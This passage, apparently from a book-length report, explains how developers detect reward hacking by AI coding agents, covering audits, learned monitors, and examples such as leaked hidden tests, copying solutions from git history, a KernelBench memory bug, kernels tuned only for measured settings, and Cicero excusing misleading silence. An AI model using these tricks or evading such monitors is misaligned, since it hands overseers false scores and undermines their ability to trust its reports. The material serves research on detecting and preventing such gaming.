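The last check was for clusters of identical scores. Honest attempts at a hard task seldom get exactly the same score, so a large cluster suggests that many sessions gave the same trivial answer, as the WebAssembly interpreters did when they printed "error" for every program. Like the spike at eight minutes in the ambulance records, a cluster can also have an innocent cause. If a grader awards marks in large steps, honest scores will cluster too, as response times did at the trust where staff rounded to whole minutes.

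As part of the same check, the company took the three best sessions in each environment, rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits and examined what it did. With 147 environments, that made at most 441 sessions per audit. Training reinforces the best sessions most strongly, so they are a sensible place to look. Whoever examines the work needs to know what the task was for, but doesn't need to expect a particular trick.

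Several exploits from the run are obvious to anyone who reads the submitted program. Agents had to write a version of Redis, a database server, in the programming language Rust, and one team's Rust program just started a server written in Python. Another team had to write a C compiler, and its compiler produced programs that called gcc, an existing C compiler, to do the work. A third team copied an existing library into its own code under a new name. Tests of behavior are poor at catching these tricks because the borrowed software behaves correctly.

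Results can also be suspiciously good without any cluster. In an environment where agents bet on cricket matches, they won 61.8 percent of their bets, while a well-calibrated market implied they would win 57.5 percent. Zarov and colleagues think the model may have remembered the results of real matches from its earlier training on text. Lie reasoned similarly about stock options.

The table lists the main problems that the audits found. An environment can appear in several rows.

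| Problem | Typical case | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Feedback or error messages contain the answer or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Crashed sessions | The software runs out of memory or stalls | 49 |
| Repeated submissions | Agents can submit again after the final result and get a new grade | 48 |
| Wrong grades and broken tasks | The reference solution is wrong, or no answer can pass | 34 |
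| Constant answers | "Always fail" earns much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program meant to be written from scratch calls an existing one | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The solution is still in the project's history or online | 14 |
| Badly designed rewards | The reward grows with the number of commands an agent uses | 11 |
| Lookup tables | The program contains the answers to the public tests | 2 |

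Many of the 305 fixes dealt with ordinary software faults rather than exploits. The most common problem was in a set of programming tasks called SWE-rebench V2, where every failed submission produced a message that listed the hidden tests by name. An agent could use this information on its next attempt just by reading its feedback.

Other developers had published some of these environments. In 519 of the 2,698 coding tasks from the MiMo project, about a fifth, the finished solution was still in the files the agents received. A code reviewer could have found this flaw, so it is surprising that it survived until training. Perhaps reviewers concentrate on the grader and give less thought to everything else an agent can open.

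General Reasoning had better records than most people who investigate human cheating. Jacob and Levitt had to infer what teachers had done from answer sheets, and the ambulance inspectors relied on times that staff could change. The Avalon-M1 platform logs every command in a place the agents can't reach.

But the company could rely less on tips, which uncover more human fraud than any other method. Avalon-M1's agents work in teams of up to nine and can read each other's records. In safety tests, they almost always refused to take part in harmful actions. But in two of three scenarios, one about a cyberattack and one about an attempt to take control from humans, they reported such actions to people less often as training went on. The company suspects this happened because training never rewarded reporting. The scenarios didn't involve reward hacking, but the results give little reason to expect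 agents to report teammates who exploit a grader.

A suspicious session still has to be checked. Zarov and colleagues confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training agents for a wide range of uses, describes a similar step in which a language model sorts suspicious high-scoring sessions, separating real reward hacking from judge mistakes, environment errors and overly lenient grading criteria.

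### Comparing groups of sessions

The Avalon-M1 checks find exploits that visibly affect the score or break a general rule. An exploit can also show up as repeated, unusual behavior. If one model keeps doing something that other models rarely do on the same tasks, a reviewer has a reason to look at it, even without any idea of what is wrong.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool on this principle. It splits each session into single actions and has a language model summarize every action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the probable purpose. The summaries leave out names specific to a project, so that the same move in two different programs gets nearly the same description. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. For each point $p$ on the map it calculates

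$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat{f}_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$'s actions around that point and $K$ is the number of groups. A group can be one model, or one version of a task. Where $\Delta_g$ is high, the group does something unusually often, and a person reads a few examples to decide whether it matters.

The tool exposed an unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a software library. MiniMax-M2.5 stood out from 14 other models because it often looked through the project's history. The benchmark's designers had forgotten to delete that history, which still contained the original code, and the model was copying it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50 to 18.8 percent, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each. MiniMax-M2.5 also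 took almost four times as long, so its earlier speed had been another sign of the copying.

Finding the flaw took less than ten minutes of a person's time. To measure the time saved more carefully, Zhong and colleagues had the tool rank actions for review in Commit0 and two other sets of sessions with known exploits. On average, a reviewer following the ranking reached a clear case of cheating by the first, third or fourth action, depending on the set. A reviewer picking actions at random would have needed to check 6, 29 or 91 actions.

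The method needs a comparison group that behaves differently. If all the models had copied from the history equally often, the copying would not have stood out. The method also misses an exploit that occurs in only one session, which is too rare to form a cluster. In a training run, it is natural to compare the current model with an earlier version. New honest skills would also stand out in that comparison, so a person still has to distinguish them from exploits.

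Planted exploits are much easier to detect because software can check for them directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) hid loopholes, such as a file containing the solution, in text-based games.

The results suggest where to look for exploits that nobody planted. Most models cheated more often as the games got harder. When three models played ten rounds of the word game Wordle with memory of earlier rounds, they often took several rounds to discover the loophole, then used it almost every time. Cheating in the Chicago classrooms followed a similar pattern. An overseer who has confirmed one exploit should therefore read what the same agents did next, then check the hardest tasks.

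### Models that read sessions

Many developers also use a monitor, usually a language model, to read sessions and flag suspected exploits. It can read far more than people can, and unlike a search for signatures, it might recognize an exploit that nobody has described to it.

Gabor and colleagues built EvilGenie, a set of programming problems that are easy to cheat on, and used it to compare monitors with two simpler methods. One was to hold back some of the tests. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may contain memorized answers. Of 14 programs that fit this pattern, seven were exploits, three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or failed on an unusual case.

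Hidden tests also let some bad solutions through. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed because the tests covered too few kinds of input. The other simple method, watching for changes to the test files, mostly flagged cases where Google's Gemini agent deleted a file after its correct solution had passed, apparently to clean up.

Language models did better when they judged the finished programs. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-5 flagged one legitimate program and missed no known exploit, and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. Only the oldest judge, GPT-3.5, did badly. However, the comparison included only 12 real cases of gaming. Apart from some spot checks, people reviewed only the programs that at least one method had flagged, so they probably would not have noticed an exploit that every method missed. The problems came from programming contests, which define exactly what a correct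 answer is. Gabor and colleagues note that judges have done much worse on larger software projects.

Monitors can also work well on longer sessions. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each session in their Terminal Wrench collection looked. When it could read the agents' full reasoning, it achieved an AUC of 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen exploit session had a 97% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

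Even a monitor that scores 0.97 can raise many false alarms when exploits are rare. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest sessions, the monitor caught 82 percent of the exploits. Suppose an audit covers 100,000 sessions and 1,000 of them contain an exploit. The monitor would flag about 820 of those and 4,950 honest sessions, so only one flag in seven would be correct. The agents in Terminal Wrench had also been told to cheat, and they may have discussed it more openly than an agent that starts cheating during training.

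The monitor did less well when the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning and left only their actions. Zhong and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Baker and others at OpenAI, report that penalizing suspicious thoughts can teach a model to hide its intentions and keep cheating, so developers who want to continue reading a model's reasoning have to be careful how they use it.

Monitors are also more useful if they recognize exploits that fail. In EvilGenie, Claude Code sometimes wrote the answers to a few tests into its program and still didn't pass the rest. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such attempts in *HACKTRACE*, using 173,561 coding sessions by a small model, Qwen3-8B. They trained several kinds of monitors, some of which read the model's internal activity while it was writing. On tasks where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained to recognize only successful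 exploits had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 at detecting attempts. The lowest of these is much worse than guessing, presumably because the training treated failed exploits as innocent behavior. Monitors trained on all attempts had AUCs between 0.96 and 1.00. This matters early in training, when a failed attempt may be the first sign of an exploit that a better model will carry out successfully.

Showing a monitor several sessions at once can also help it detect exploits. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with 517 coding sessions, 249 of them honest. A model wrote the sessions to imitate real work, and engineers checked them. The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent on detection when it judged sessions separately and 63 percent when it could compare them. Unlike AUC, this score combines the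 accuracy of the monitor's flags with the share of cases it finds. All the models were better at identifying the type of exploit when most of the other sessions shown were honest. Once an exploit has spread through a training run, a monitor may therefore have too few honest sessions for comparison, which is a reason to keep some early ones.

### Describing an exploit without recognizing it

Monitors can fail even when they correctly identify what an agent has done. Kezendirane (2026) found this in *Hacking or Just Failing?* while testing whether monitors can distinguish gaming from honest incompetence. Both can produce an undeserved score, and honest incompetence is far more common.

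The agents in this study had to check four fictional orders against their delivery records, noting how much of each order had arrived and citing the evidence. Two other orders weren't part of the assignment. Each agent saw a score equal to the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. Two of its tools were deliberately too permissive and let it remove a required order from the list or mark an order complete without doing the work.

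The score alone can't distinguish such an exploit from a mistake. Suppose an agent has six orders and handles three correctly. It scores 100 percent if it drops the other three from the list, but also if it works on all six, gets three wrong and marks all six complete in good faith. To label each session correctly, Kezendirane replayed the actions and then reversed the suspicious ones. Restoring the dropped orders cuts the cheating agent's score to 50 percent, while the honest agent's score stays the same because there is nothing to reverse.

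The main test used 60 sessions by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had not been told to cheat. It attempted one of the two exploits in 14 sessions and failed honestly in 35. Most of the rest were honest successes. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged the sessions as monitors. Llama had completed the task correctly in only 2 of 10 trials, and Gemini in 9 of 10.

Kezendirane tested the monitors with two different sets of instructions. The narrow set defined manipulation as only the two known exploits. The broad set included any action that raises the score without real progress, and gave the two exploits as examples. The table shows the results when the monitors saw the full log of actions and a summary of what each action had changed. Its last row shows the results for a simple program that checks for the two exploits.

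| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, narrow instructions | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama, broad instructions | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini, narrow instructions | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini, broad instructions | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Program with two rules | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

Changing Llama's instructions only traded false alarms for missed exploits. Its false alarms also had little to do with inflated scores. In a later test on sessions by an even smaller agent, Llama with the narrow instructions flagged 48 percent of honest failures and 35 percent of honest successes, and nearly all of those failures scored lower than the work deserved.

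Gemini was clearly the better monitor, although its AUC of 0.80 is imprecise because there were only 14 exploit sessions (95 percent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.93). The program with two rules beat both models, so a model is unnecessary for these exploits and worth using only if it catches something the rules don't cover.

To test this, Kezendirane wrote sessions containing an exploit that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned. An agent that has completed two of its four orders scores 50 percent. If it adds the two orders outside the assignment to its list and completes them properly, it has finished four of six, and its score rises to 67 percent. Kezendirane calls this scope padding.

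Gemini flagged none of the first five padded sessions and none of the 25 later ones, regardless of the instructions and evidence it was given. Yet it had usually detected the extra orders. Of its 100 explanations for the later sessions, 82 mentioned them. For the earlier sessions, it typically described the extra work accurately and then classified the session as an unfinished task. That classification was correct under the narrow instructions, but padding exactly fits the broad definition of manipulation.

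Llama flagged all 25 padded sessions. When it saw only the log of actions, it also correctly passed 25 honest sessions that had the same number of unfinished orders. But all of its explanations were wrong. It claimed the agent had removed required orders from the list, when the agent had added unnecessary ones. When it also saw the summary of changes, it flagged 15 of the 25 honest sessions. Its alarm could still be useful, but a reviewer who looked for the missing orders and found them all in place might well dismiss it.

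Recognizing an unfamiliar exploit takes two abilities, and a monitor can have one without the other. It has to see what the agent did, and it has to work out how that affected the score and whether the score still means what it should. People tend to do both at once when they understand the task. A manager who needs four particular orders checked will not be impressed that someone checked two others, but an observer who doesn't understand the task will see the extra work as diligence.

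Other monitors have excused exploits in the same way. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent that had looked up the correct fix in a project's history, and the model called this "a routine investigation step". It reversed this assessment as soon as they told it about the exploit. Deshpande and colleagues found that monitors often attributed worthless solutions to poor engineering, or accepted them because the user in the session had been satisfied.

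The evidence for this gap is limited. Kezendirane used a single artificial task, all the padded sessions followed one script, and Gemini ran with its thinking set to a minimum. A stronger monitor might make the connection, as might one that had to recalculate the score without the suspicious action. Removing the two extra orders brings the score back from 67 to 50 percent. No one has tested this recalculation with a monitor, which would still have to choose the right action to remove.

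Giving monitors examples of exploits has had mixed results. Zhong and colleagues gave several monitors instructions that included six examples their tool had found. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest sessions, the examples raised the share of exploits GPT-4.1 caught from 36 percent to 44 percent. But the share caught by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger monitor, fell from 86 percent to 58 percent. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on those particular tricks.

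It may be better to have monitors describe behavior and people judge it. In Zhong and colleagues' tool, the language model only summarizes actions and doesn't decide whether they are wrong. If a hundred summaries mentioned orders outside the assignment, a reviewer would soon ask why the agents were dealing with them.

Once a person has recognized a new exploit, they can add it to the list. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes a way to automate the recognition as well. After each stretch of training, the developers sample sessions, favoring those that passed the tests or set off the monitor, and an AI reviewer searches them for new shortcuts. In a run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high even as the share of honest solutions fell.

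An automated reviewer lists only what it judges to be a shortcut, and published rates of reward hacking have the same limitation. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2 percent of sessions throughout the training of both its models. That figure excludes any exploit that the auditors saw but mistook for honest work.

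## Telling an exploit from an ingenious solution

An agent that scores well by doing something strange may have found an exploit or a good solution that nobody had thought of before. Training reinforces both in the same way, and Dharna and colleagues trace both to the same kind of search. An overseer who treats every strange strategy as gaming will also train the model to avoid ingenious solutions.

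### Odd moves that turned out to be good

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it made a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. David Silver of DeepMind recalled that players wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. For the next hour or two, staff following the match at DeepMind's London office didn't know how the game would go. AlphaGo won, and according to Silver the idea is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

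The poker program Libratus caused similar confusion in 2017. With \$100 in the pot, a person will usually bet \$25 to \$100, or perhaps \$150 when feeling bold. Libratus sometimes bet around \$10,000. Strong players had long dismissed such "overbets" as something bad players did. Noam Brown, who led the project, said that at the end of each day the team gave Libratus's opponents a log of every hand it had held, far more than poker players normally learn about a rival. They still lost, and overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

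In both cases the experts' first reaction was a poor guide, but the result of the game was reliable. AlphaGo chose its moves partly by using a neural network to estimate who was winning, and this estimate could have been wrong in the same way as any learned grader's. But the network didn't determine who won the game. Anyone who knows the rules can count the territory, and Lee Sedol was trying hard to punish any bad move.

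A strategy can be a discovery even if experts don't adopt it. Diplodocus, a program by Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which the players can't talk to each other. When it played Germany, traditionally an army power, it built a fleet that was little use for defense and went all out for Scandinavia. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, suspects that experienced players could improve their average results by copying this opening, but won't play it because it can ruin a game that would otherwise have gone well.

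The result of a game doesn't always show whether a strategy was an exploit, either, because that can depend on what the designers wanted. Another Meta program, Cicero, plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate before they move. Meta designed it to send messages that matched its plans. When an honest message would have hurt its position, Cicero often sent nothing and later apologized for not having seen the other player's message in time. Players often forgave it. This was skillful play if Meta wanted a program that wins at Diplomacy, but if it wanted one that never misleads anyone, the apology was a way around the rule.

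### Sakana's fast programs

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced what looked like another success of this kind. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes a system in which language models rewrite common AI operations as kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip. The system tests batches of kernels, shows the best ones to the models and prompts them for faster versions. On 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, it produced kernels at least as fast as the standard software, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. For a few operations the reported speedup was 50 times or more.

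The team had checked its best kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial or exploitative code. But a Twitter user called main_horse tested some of the published kernels and found that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compared this to marking your own homework.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a bug in KernelBench that fits this account. The harness first ran the reference program, which wrote its correct answers into a block of memory. It then ran the kernel under test, giving it the same block for its output without clearing it. Suppose the task is to compute 1,000 numbers. A kernel that computes only the first 100 leaves the reference's other 900 in place, so the harness compares those 900 with themselves and marks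 them correct. The kernel also looks fast because it does only a tenth of the work. The fix was to run the tested kernel before the reference.

Leaving the answers in a chip's memory is the same mistake as handing out exam papers with the answers filled in, but it is harder to notice because nobody looks at the leftover numbers in memory.

There was also a warning sign that didn't require reading any code. A chip can do only so much arithmetic and move only so much data per second, so the shortest possible time for a task is roughly

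$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right)$$

In an example from the Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the limit is 0.138 milliseconds, and something is wrong if a kernel appears to finish sooner. Real kernels rarely come close to the limit, so many false speedups will stay within it. A kernel might also beat the limit legitimately by using a new method with less arithmetic, if the designer calculated the limit for the old method. A time below the limit is therefore a reason to investigate the kernel, but not proof of an exploit.

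Sakana researchers Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) later measured how much the benchmark's flaws mattered in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. A newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels that passed KernelBench's checks had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The team then built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions, and the system still made some operations up to 2.5 times faster on it.

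The same search had produced both real improvements and exploits, and nobody could distinguish them using the reported score. AlphaGo's strange move led to a result that anyone could check without using AlphaGo. Sakana's speedup figures came from the software that contained the flaw, so they remained uncertain until somebody ran the kernels another way.

### Running the work somewhere else

An overseer judging a suspicious success can start by rebuilding what the agent produced, because a score or the agent's own summary won't show, for example, that a kernel computes only a tenth of its output. The overseer can then run the work under conditions the grader didn't cover. An exploit usually depends on some detail of the test, so it is more likely than a good idea to fail when those details change.

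Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, tried this on kernels for Apple's graphics chips. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each proposed one new kernel per round, and the software kept it only if it beat the previous best score. Nobody asked the models to cheat. The software scored kernels on a few settings, such as particular input sizes, and left one setting per task unused during the search. The models achieved speedups of at least 5 percent in 53 cases. In 16 of these, or 30 percent, the winning kernel gave a wrong answer or lost its speedup when Gallego ran it on the unused setting.

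Gallego then read the code of all 16 to find out why. The table shows some typical cases and one kernel that passed for the wrong reason. A speedup below 1 means the new kernel was slower than the one the model started with.

| Task and model | Speedup on measured settings | Speedup on unused setting | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck (cryptography), Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Only the measured case had a fast route |
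| 3D Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | Only the measured sizes had a fast route |
| LogUp-GKR (cryptography), Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong answer | Code that the tests never ran contained a wrong constant |
| Bucket sorting, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | The method suited only evenly spread data |
| Wave simulation, Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 | The chip was already at its limit |
| Keccak hashing, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 15.7 | The instructions had revealed the unused setting |

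Eleven of the 16 kernels treated the measured settings differently from the rest. Three others used a method that happened to suit the test data. The remaining two were legitimate. The wave simulation was faster on small grids, but on the new grid even the original kernel used 97 percent of what the hardware could deliver, which left little room for improvement. An overseer who counted every failed transfer as an exploit would have penalized a real improvement.

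The Keccak kernel is an example of the opposite mistake. A new condition is a useful test only if the agent couldn't have prepared for it, but three of the task descriptions mentioned the setting that was supposed to stay hidden, and some models wrote a separate fast route for it. When Gallego removed the mention and repeated the search, those routes disappeared. For one of these tasks, GPT-5.5's first kernel had run 2.31 times faster on that setting, while its new one ran at 0.68 times the original speed.

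Code can treat particular cases specially without being an exploit. On another task, Opus 4.7 wrote a separate code path for each of the three sizes given in the instructions and tuned all three equally well. Human programmers do this routinely. It becomes gaming when a model tunes only the code path being measured, even though the instructions call for code that works in general, as Gallego's instructions did.

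### Comparing with a solution known to be right

An overseer can test a kernel by running it on a new input size, but it may be less obvious what to try on a software fix. If the overseer has a reference solution, they can use it to get the right answer for any input, including ones the original tests missed.

Rajan, whose attacks on coding tasks had exploit rates that varied widely by attacker, also examined work that had already earned a reward. The developers of the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B had trained it on 5,016 sessions, kept because the agent's patch passed the task's tests. Rajan recovered 3,973 of the patches and found that 280 matched the reference. From the rest, Rajan took one patch per task in 12 software projects and ran it beside the reference on a small set of inputs, which gave a clear result for 873 patches.

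When recovering the patches, the first version of Rajan's software dropped any new source files they had created, and correcting this changed 5 of the 873.

| Finding | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved differently from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaved differently on an input that the issue described | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged wrong by the first reviewer | 60 | 6.9% |
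| Judged wrong by both of the main reviewers | 56 | 6.4% |
| Judged wrong by at least one of them | 92 | 10.5% |

The "issue" is the bug report that the agent had to resolve. Most of the differences were unrelated to it. For example, the report might be about a function that crashes on empty lists, while the difference is in how two good programmers handle a negative number.

Running the code identified the 169 patches but could not show whether their differences mattered, so Rajan gave Claude Opus 5.5 the issue, both patches and the results. Opus judged 60 patches to be wrong, 91 to be harmless and 18 to be unclear. The harmless differences included the order of items and the format of the output. Among the wrong patches, one special-cased the exact position that the test checked in a nested data structure. Another detected the random numbers that the test would generate and looked up the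 answers in a hard-coded table. A third let a login service skip two security checks.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the same 169 patches without seeing those verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 to be wrong. The two models therefore agreed on 133 patches, or 78.7 percent. This overstates how well they agreed, because reviewers who handed out verdicts at random would agree fairly often. Opus called 35.5 percent of the patches wrong and Sonnet 52.1 percent, so at those rates chance alone would produce agreement on

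$$0.355 \times 0.521 + 0.645 \times 0.479 = 49.4\%$$

Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the reviewers covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.787 - 0.494}{1 - 0.494} = 0.58$$

That is only moderate agreement. A third reviewer, a fresh copy of Opus, judged 40 of the patches and agreed more closely with the other two, with kappas of 0.77 and 0.74. In that sample, the other two reviewers also rejected every patch that the first had called wrong. But no person reviewed any of the 169, and all the reviewers are Claude models, so they may share blind spots. The rate of wrong patches could lie outside the range from 6.4 to 10.5 percent. It would also be slightly lower as a share of all rewarded patches, because the 873 didn't include any that matched the reference.

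On R2E-Gym, a second set of training sessions, the same method gave a rate of 5.4 percent. Both figures are far below the share of patches that merely behaved differently. An overseer who treated the reference as the only right answer would have rejected more than half of the 873 patches to remove perhaps one in 14.

The reference can also be the worse solution. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. A human examiner can award marks for an answer that is better than the one in the marking guide, but when the comparison is automatic, someone has to notice the better answer first.

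Comparing a solution with a reference can't show that an agent copied the reference, because the two will match. In the coding sessions the Qwen team examined in *The Verification Horizon*, agents retrieved an existing solution in only 4.32 percent of attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72 percent of the time, against 60 percent overall. Nothing in the finished patches would have revealed the copying, so the overseer has to look at how the agents produced them.

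### Whether the difference matters

Suppose a benchmark task is to write a fast program that carries out a long calculation and then multiplies the result by zero. An agent notices that the answer is always zero and skips the calculation. This is the right choice for an engineer who wants the answer quickly, but the result is worthless to a researcher who wants to know how well the agent can program a graphics chip. Lange and colleagues found that models gained speed in KernelBench by leaving out redundant operations, and they counted this among the exploits. Testing the program can't determine whether it is an exploit or an ingenious solution, because that depends on the purpose of the task.

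In late 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, took the position that a solution undermines a measurement's validity if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that the solution was unwelcome. A score obtained this way no longer predicts how the model will do on real work. It also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions can lose to one that doesn't. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate that spirit as an important but separate issue.

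One of Gallego's cases shows why this separation is useful. Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine so that it ran 2.1 times faster in the measured mode but at about a third of the original speed in another. Its written reasoning over ten rounds never mentioned the other mode. Nothing suggests that it meant to game the test, but the score was as misleading as if it had.

Institutions that oversee people often need to know intent because they have to decide whom to punish. The Chicago schools could hardly fire a teacher for an honest mistake with the answer sheets. But a district that only wants to know how much its pupils have learned has to correct the scores whether the teacher cheated or made a mistake. Similarly, developers usually don't need to know a model's intentions to decide whether to reward a session, although they do need to know them to decide how far to trust the model.

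NIST's rule requires the evaluator to have a definite intent, but the Qwen team points out that people often can't state everything they expect until they see a result that violates it. Chicago's officials had apparently never decided whether teachers were allowed to fill in blank answers at the end of a test. An overseer may have to make such a decision for the first time after seeing an unexpected solution, and it is fairer to change the rules for future sessions than to pretend they had always been clear.

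### Whether checking is easier than producing

All this assumes that an overseer who fails to foresee an exploit still has a good chance of recognizing it. This assumption rests on a more general claim, that checking work is easier than producing it. AI researchers have argued about that claim for years because plans for supervising systems more capable than people depend on it.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Most computer scientists believe this is true of many mathematical problems, by a wide margin. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play, and companies can judge employees' work in much less time than it takes to do it. Writing a paper for a large AI conference takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet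 separate committees still reach the same decision 77 percent of the time. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds the examples of sudoku puzzles and the Instagram website, which took engineers years to build but anyone can quickly try out.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a related argument the same year. A security hole in a program can be very hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once somebody points to it. An overseer can therefore have AI systems look for flaws and check only what they report. The overseer can also reject anything too hard to check and ask for a clearer version. The Sakana episode supports the argument about flaws. The company's own checks had missed the exploit, but it could confirm and fix the problem after an outsider described it.

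John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the claim isn't true in general. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Checking becomes hard when the checker must be right about any work that might arrive, especially if the work comes from someone searching for things the checker gets wrong. Confirming one flaw also doesn't show that there are no others. To the objection that checking seems easy in many everyday cases, Wentworth replied that people wouldn't notice when they had checked something and been fooled.

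Yudkowsky objected, also in 2022, that people couldn't read a plan from a system much more intelligent than they are and tell whether its consequences would be good, because the plan would take effect through a world they only partly understand.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different tasks. A person reading one suspicious session only has to judge that session correctly, which is much easier than anticipating exploits across every session that could occur. But a grader in a training run has to judge everything the model might submit correctly, while training pushes the model toward the grader's mistakes. Wentworth describes this situation, which can arise even if the model has no wish to deceive anyone. Leike also allows for it, noting that work designed to fool the checker may be much harder to evaluate, and that even superhuman Go programs had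 simple weaknesses.

*The Verification Horizon* argues that coding agents are reversing the old relationship between writing programs and checking them. Models can easily produce complicated programs, while checking those programs reliably has become harder than writing them. In the Qwen team's view, a good check has to be cheap enough to use in training, measure what people really want, and hold up when a model is optimized against it. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but measure only a small part of what people want. Language-model judges are cheap and measure more of it but are easier to fool. Human experts measure it well and are hard to fool, but they are expensive.

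The team's own results suggest that this is more a description of what happens when a check is too far from the outcome than a law about checking. In one experiment, models built web pages, and a judge that looked only at code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the models learned to write more and more of it. A judge that had software click through the pages in a real browser didn't have this problem, and models trained with it also did better on new tasks. Wei's Instagram example holds for the same reason, since the quick way to check a website is to use it.

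The team also found that a reference solution helped a model to judge whether the tests for a coding task matched its instructions. When the model could see the reference patch, it identified 87 percent of the well-matched tasks, up from 79 percent without it. However, slightly more of the tasks it approved were unsuitable.

Checking is most reliable when a program can prove that an answer is right. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used a program verifier, which checks mathematically whether code meets a written specification, to reward a model during training. The model's success rate rose from 66.1 to 93.5 percent on one benchmark and from 56.3 to 100 percent on another. This is also how Christiano's suggestion works in practice, because the model has to supply code in a form the verifier can check.

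Even here the developers added an integrity audit that could override the verifier. Rajan's attacks show why this is sensible. In one task requiring a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, the attacker used a command that turned off the final check, and the grader accepted the result. A verifier also can't check whether the specification describes what anyone wanted.

Checks of an agent's behavior are weaker because someone has to decide what counts as cheating. When the Qwen team penalized suspicious behavior in training, the share of attempts that passed the tests by suspicious means fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent on average across three benchmarks. The share that passed without raising suspicion rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. But the team used the same kind of monitor to penalize suspicious behavior and to measure it, so the figures leave out any exploit the monitor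 didn't recognize.

Without a reference or anything to run, the overseer can rely only on judgment. The experts who first saw move 37 doubted it, although it was a good move, and Sakana's researchers inspected bad kernels and trusted them. A model used as a monitor can do no better than they did if it sees everything but finds nothing wrong, as happened with the one that noticed the extra orders.

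Leike was unsure about such cases. If reviewers can't run code because it might do damage, he wrote, it could be easier to rewrite it from scratch than to find a hidden flaw in it. He also gave an example of a flaw few reviewers would find, in which someone who controls only the random numbers used in training plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, in the finished model. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible can read all the training code and see nothing suspicious, so reviewers can recognize this kind of exploit only if they have anticipated it.

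## Repairing rewards when the tricks cannot be listed

When an overseer confirms an exploit, blocking it is enough if no other exploit earns more reward than doing the task as intended. Often another one does, and it tends to closely resemble the one just blocked.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents went through several rounds of this. The play area in the first version of the game had no edges, and Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders, who got a head start, picked up a wall and ran backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers put walls around the play area and added a penalty for leaving it. In the version described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), an agent that strayed too far lost 10 points, while hiding or seeking successfully earned 1 point at a time.

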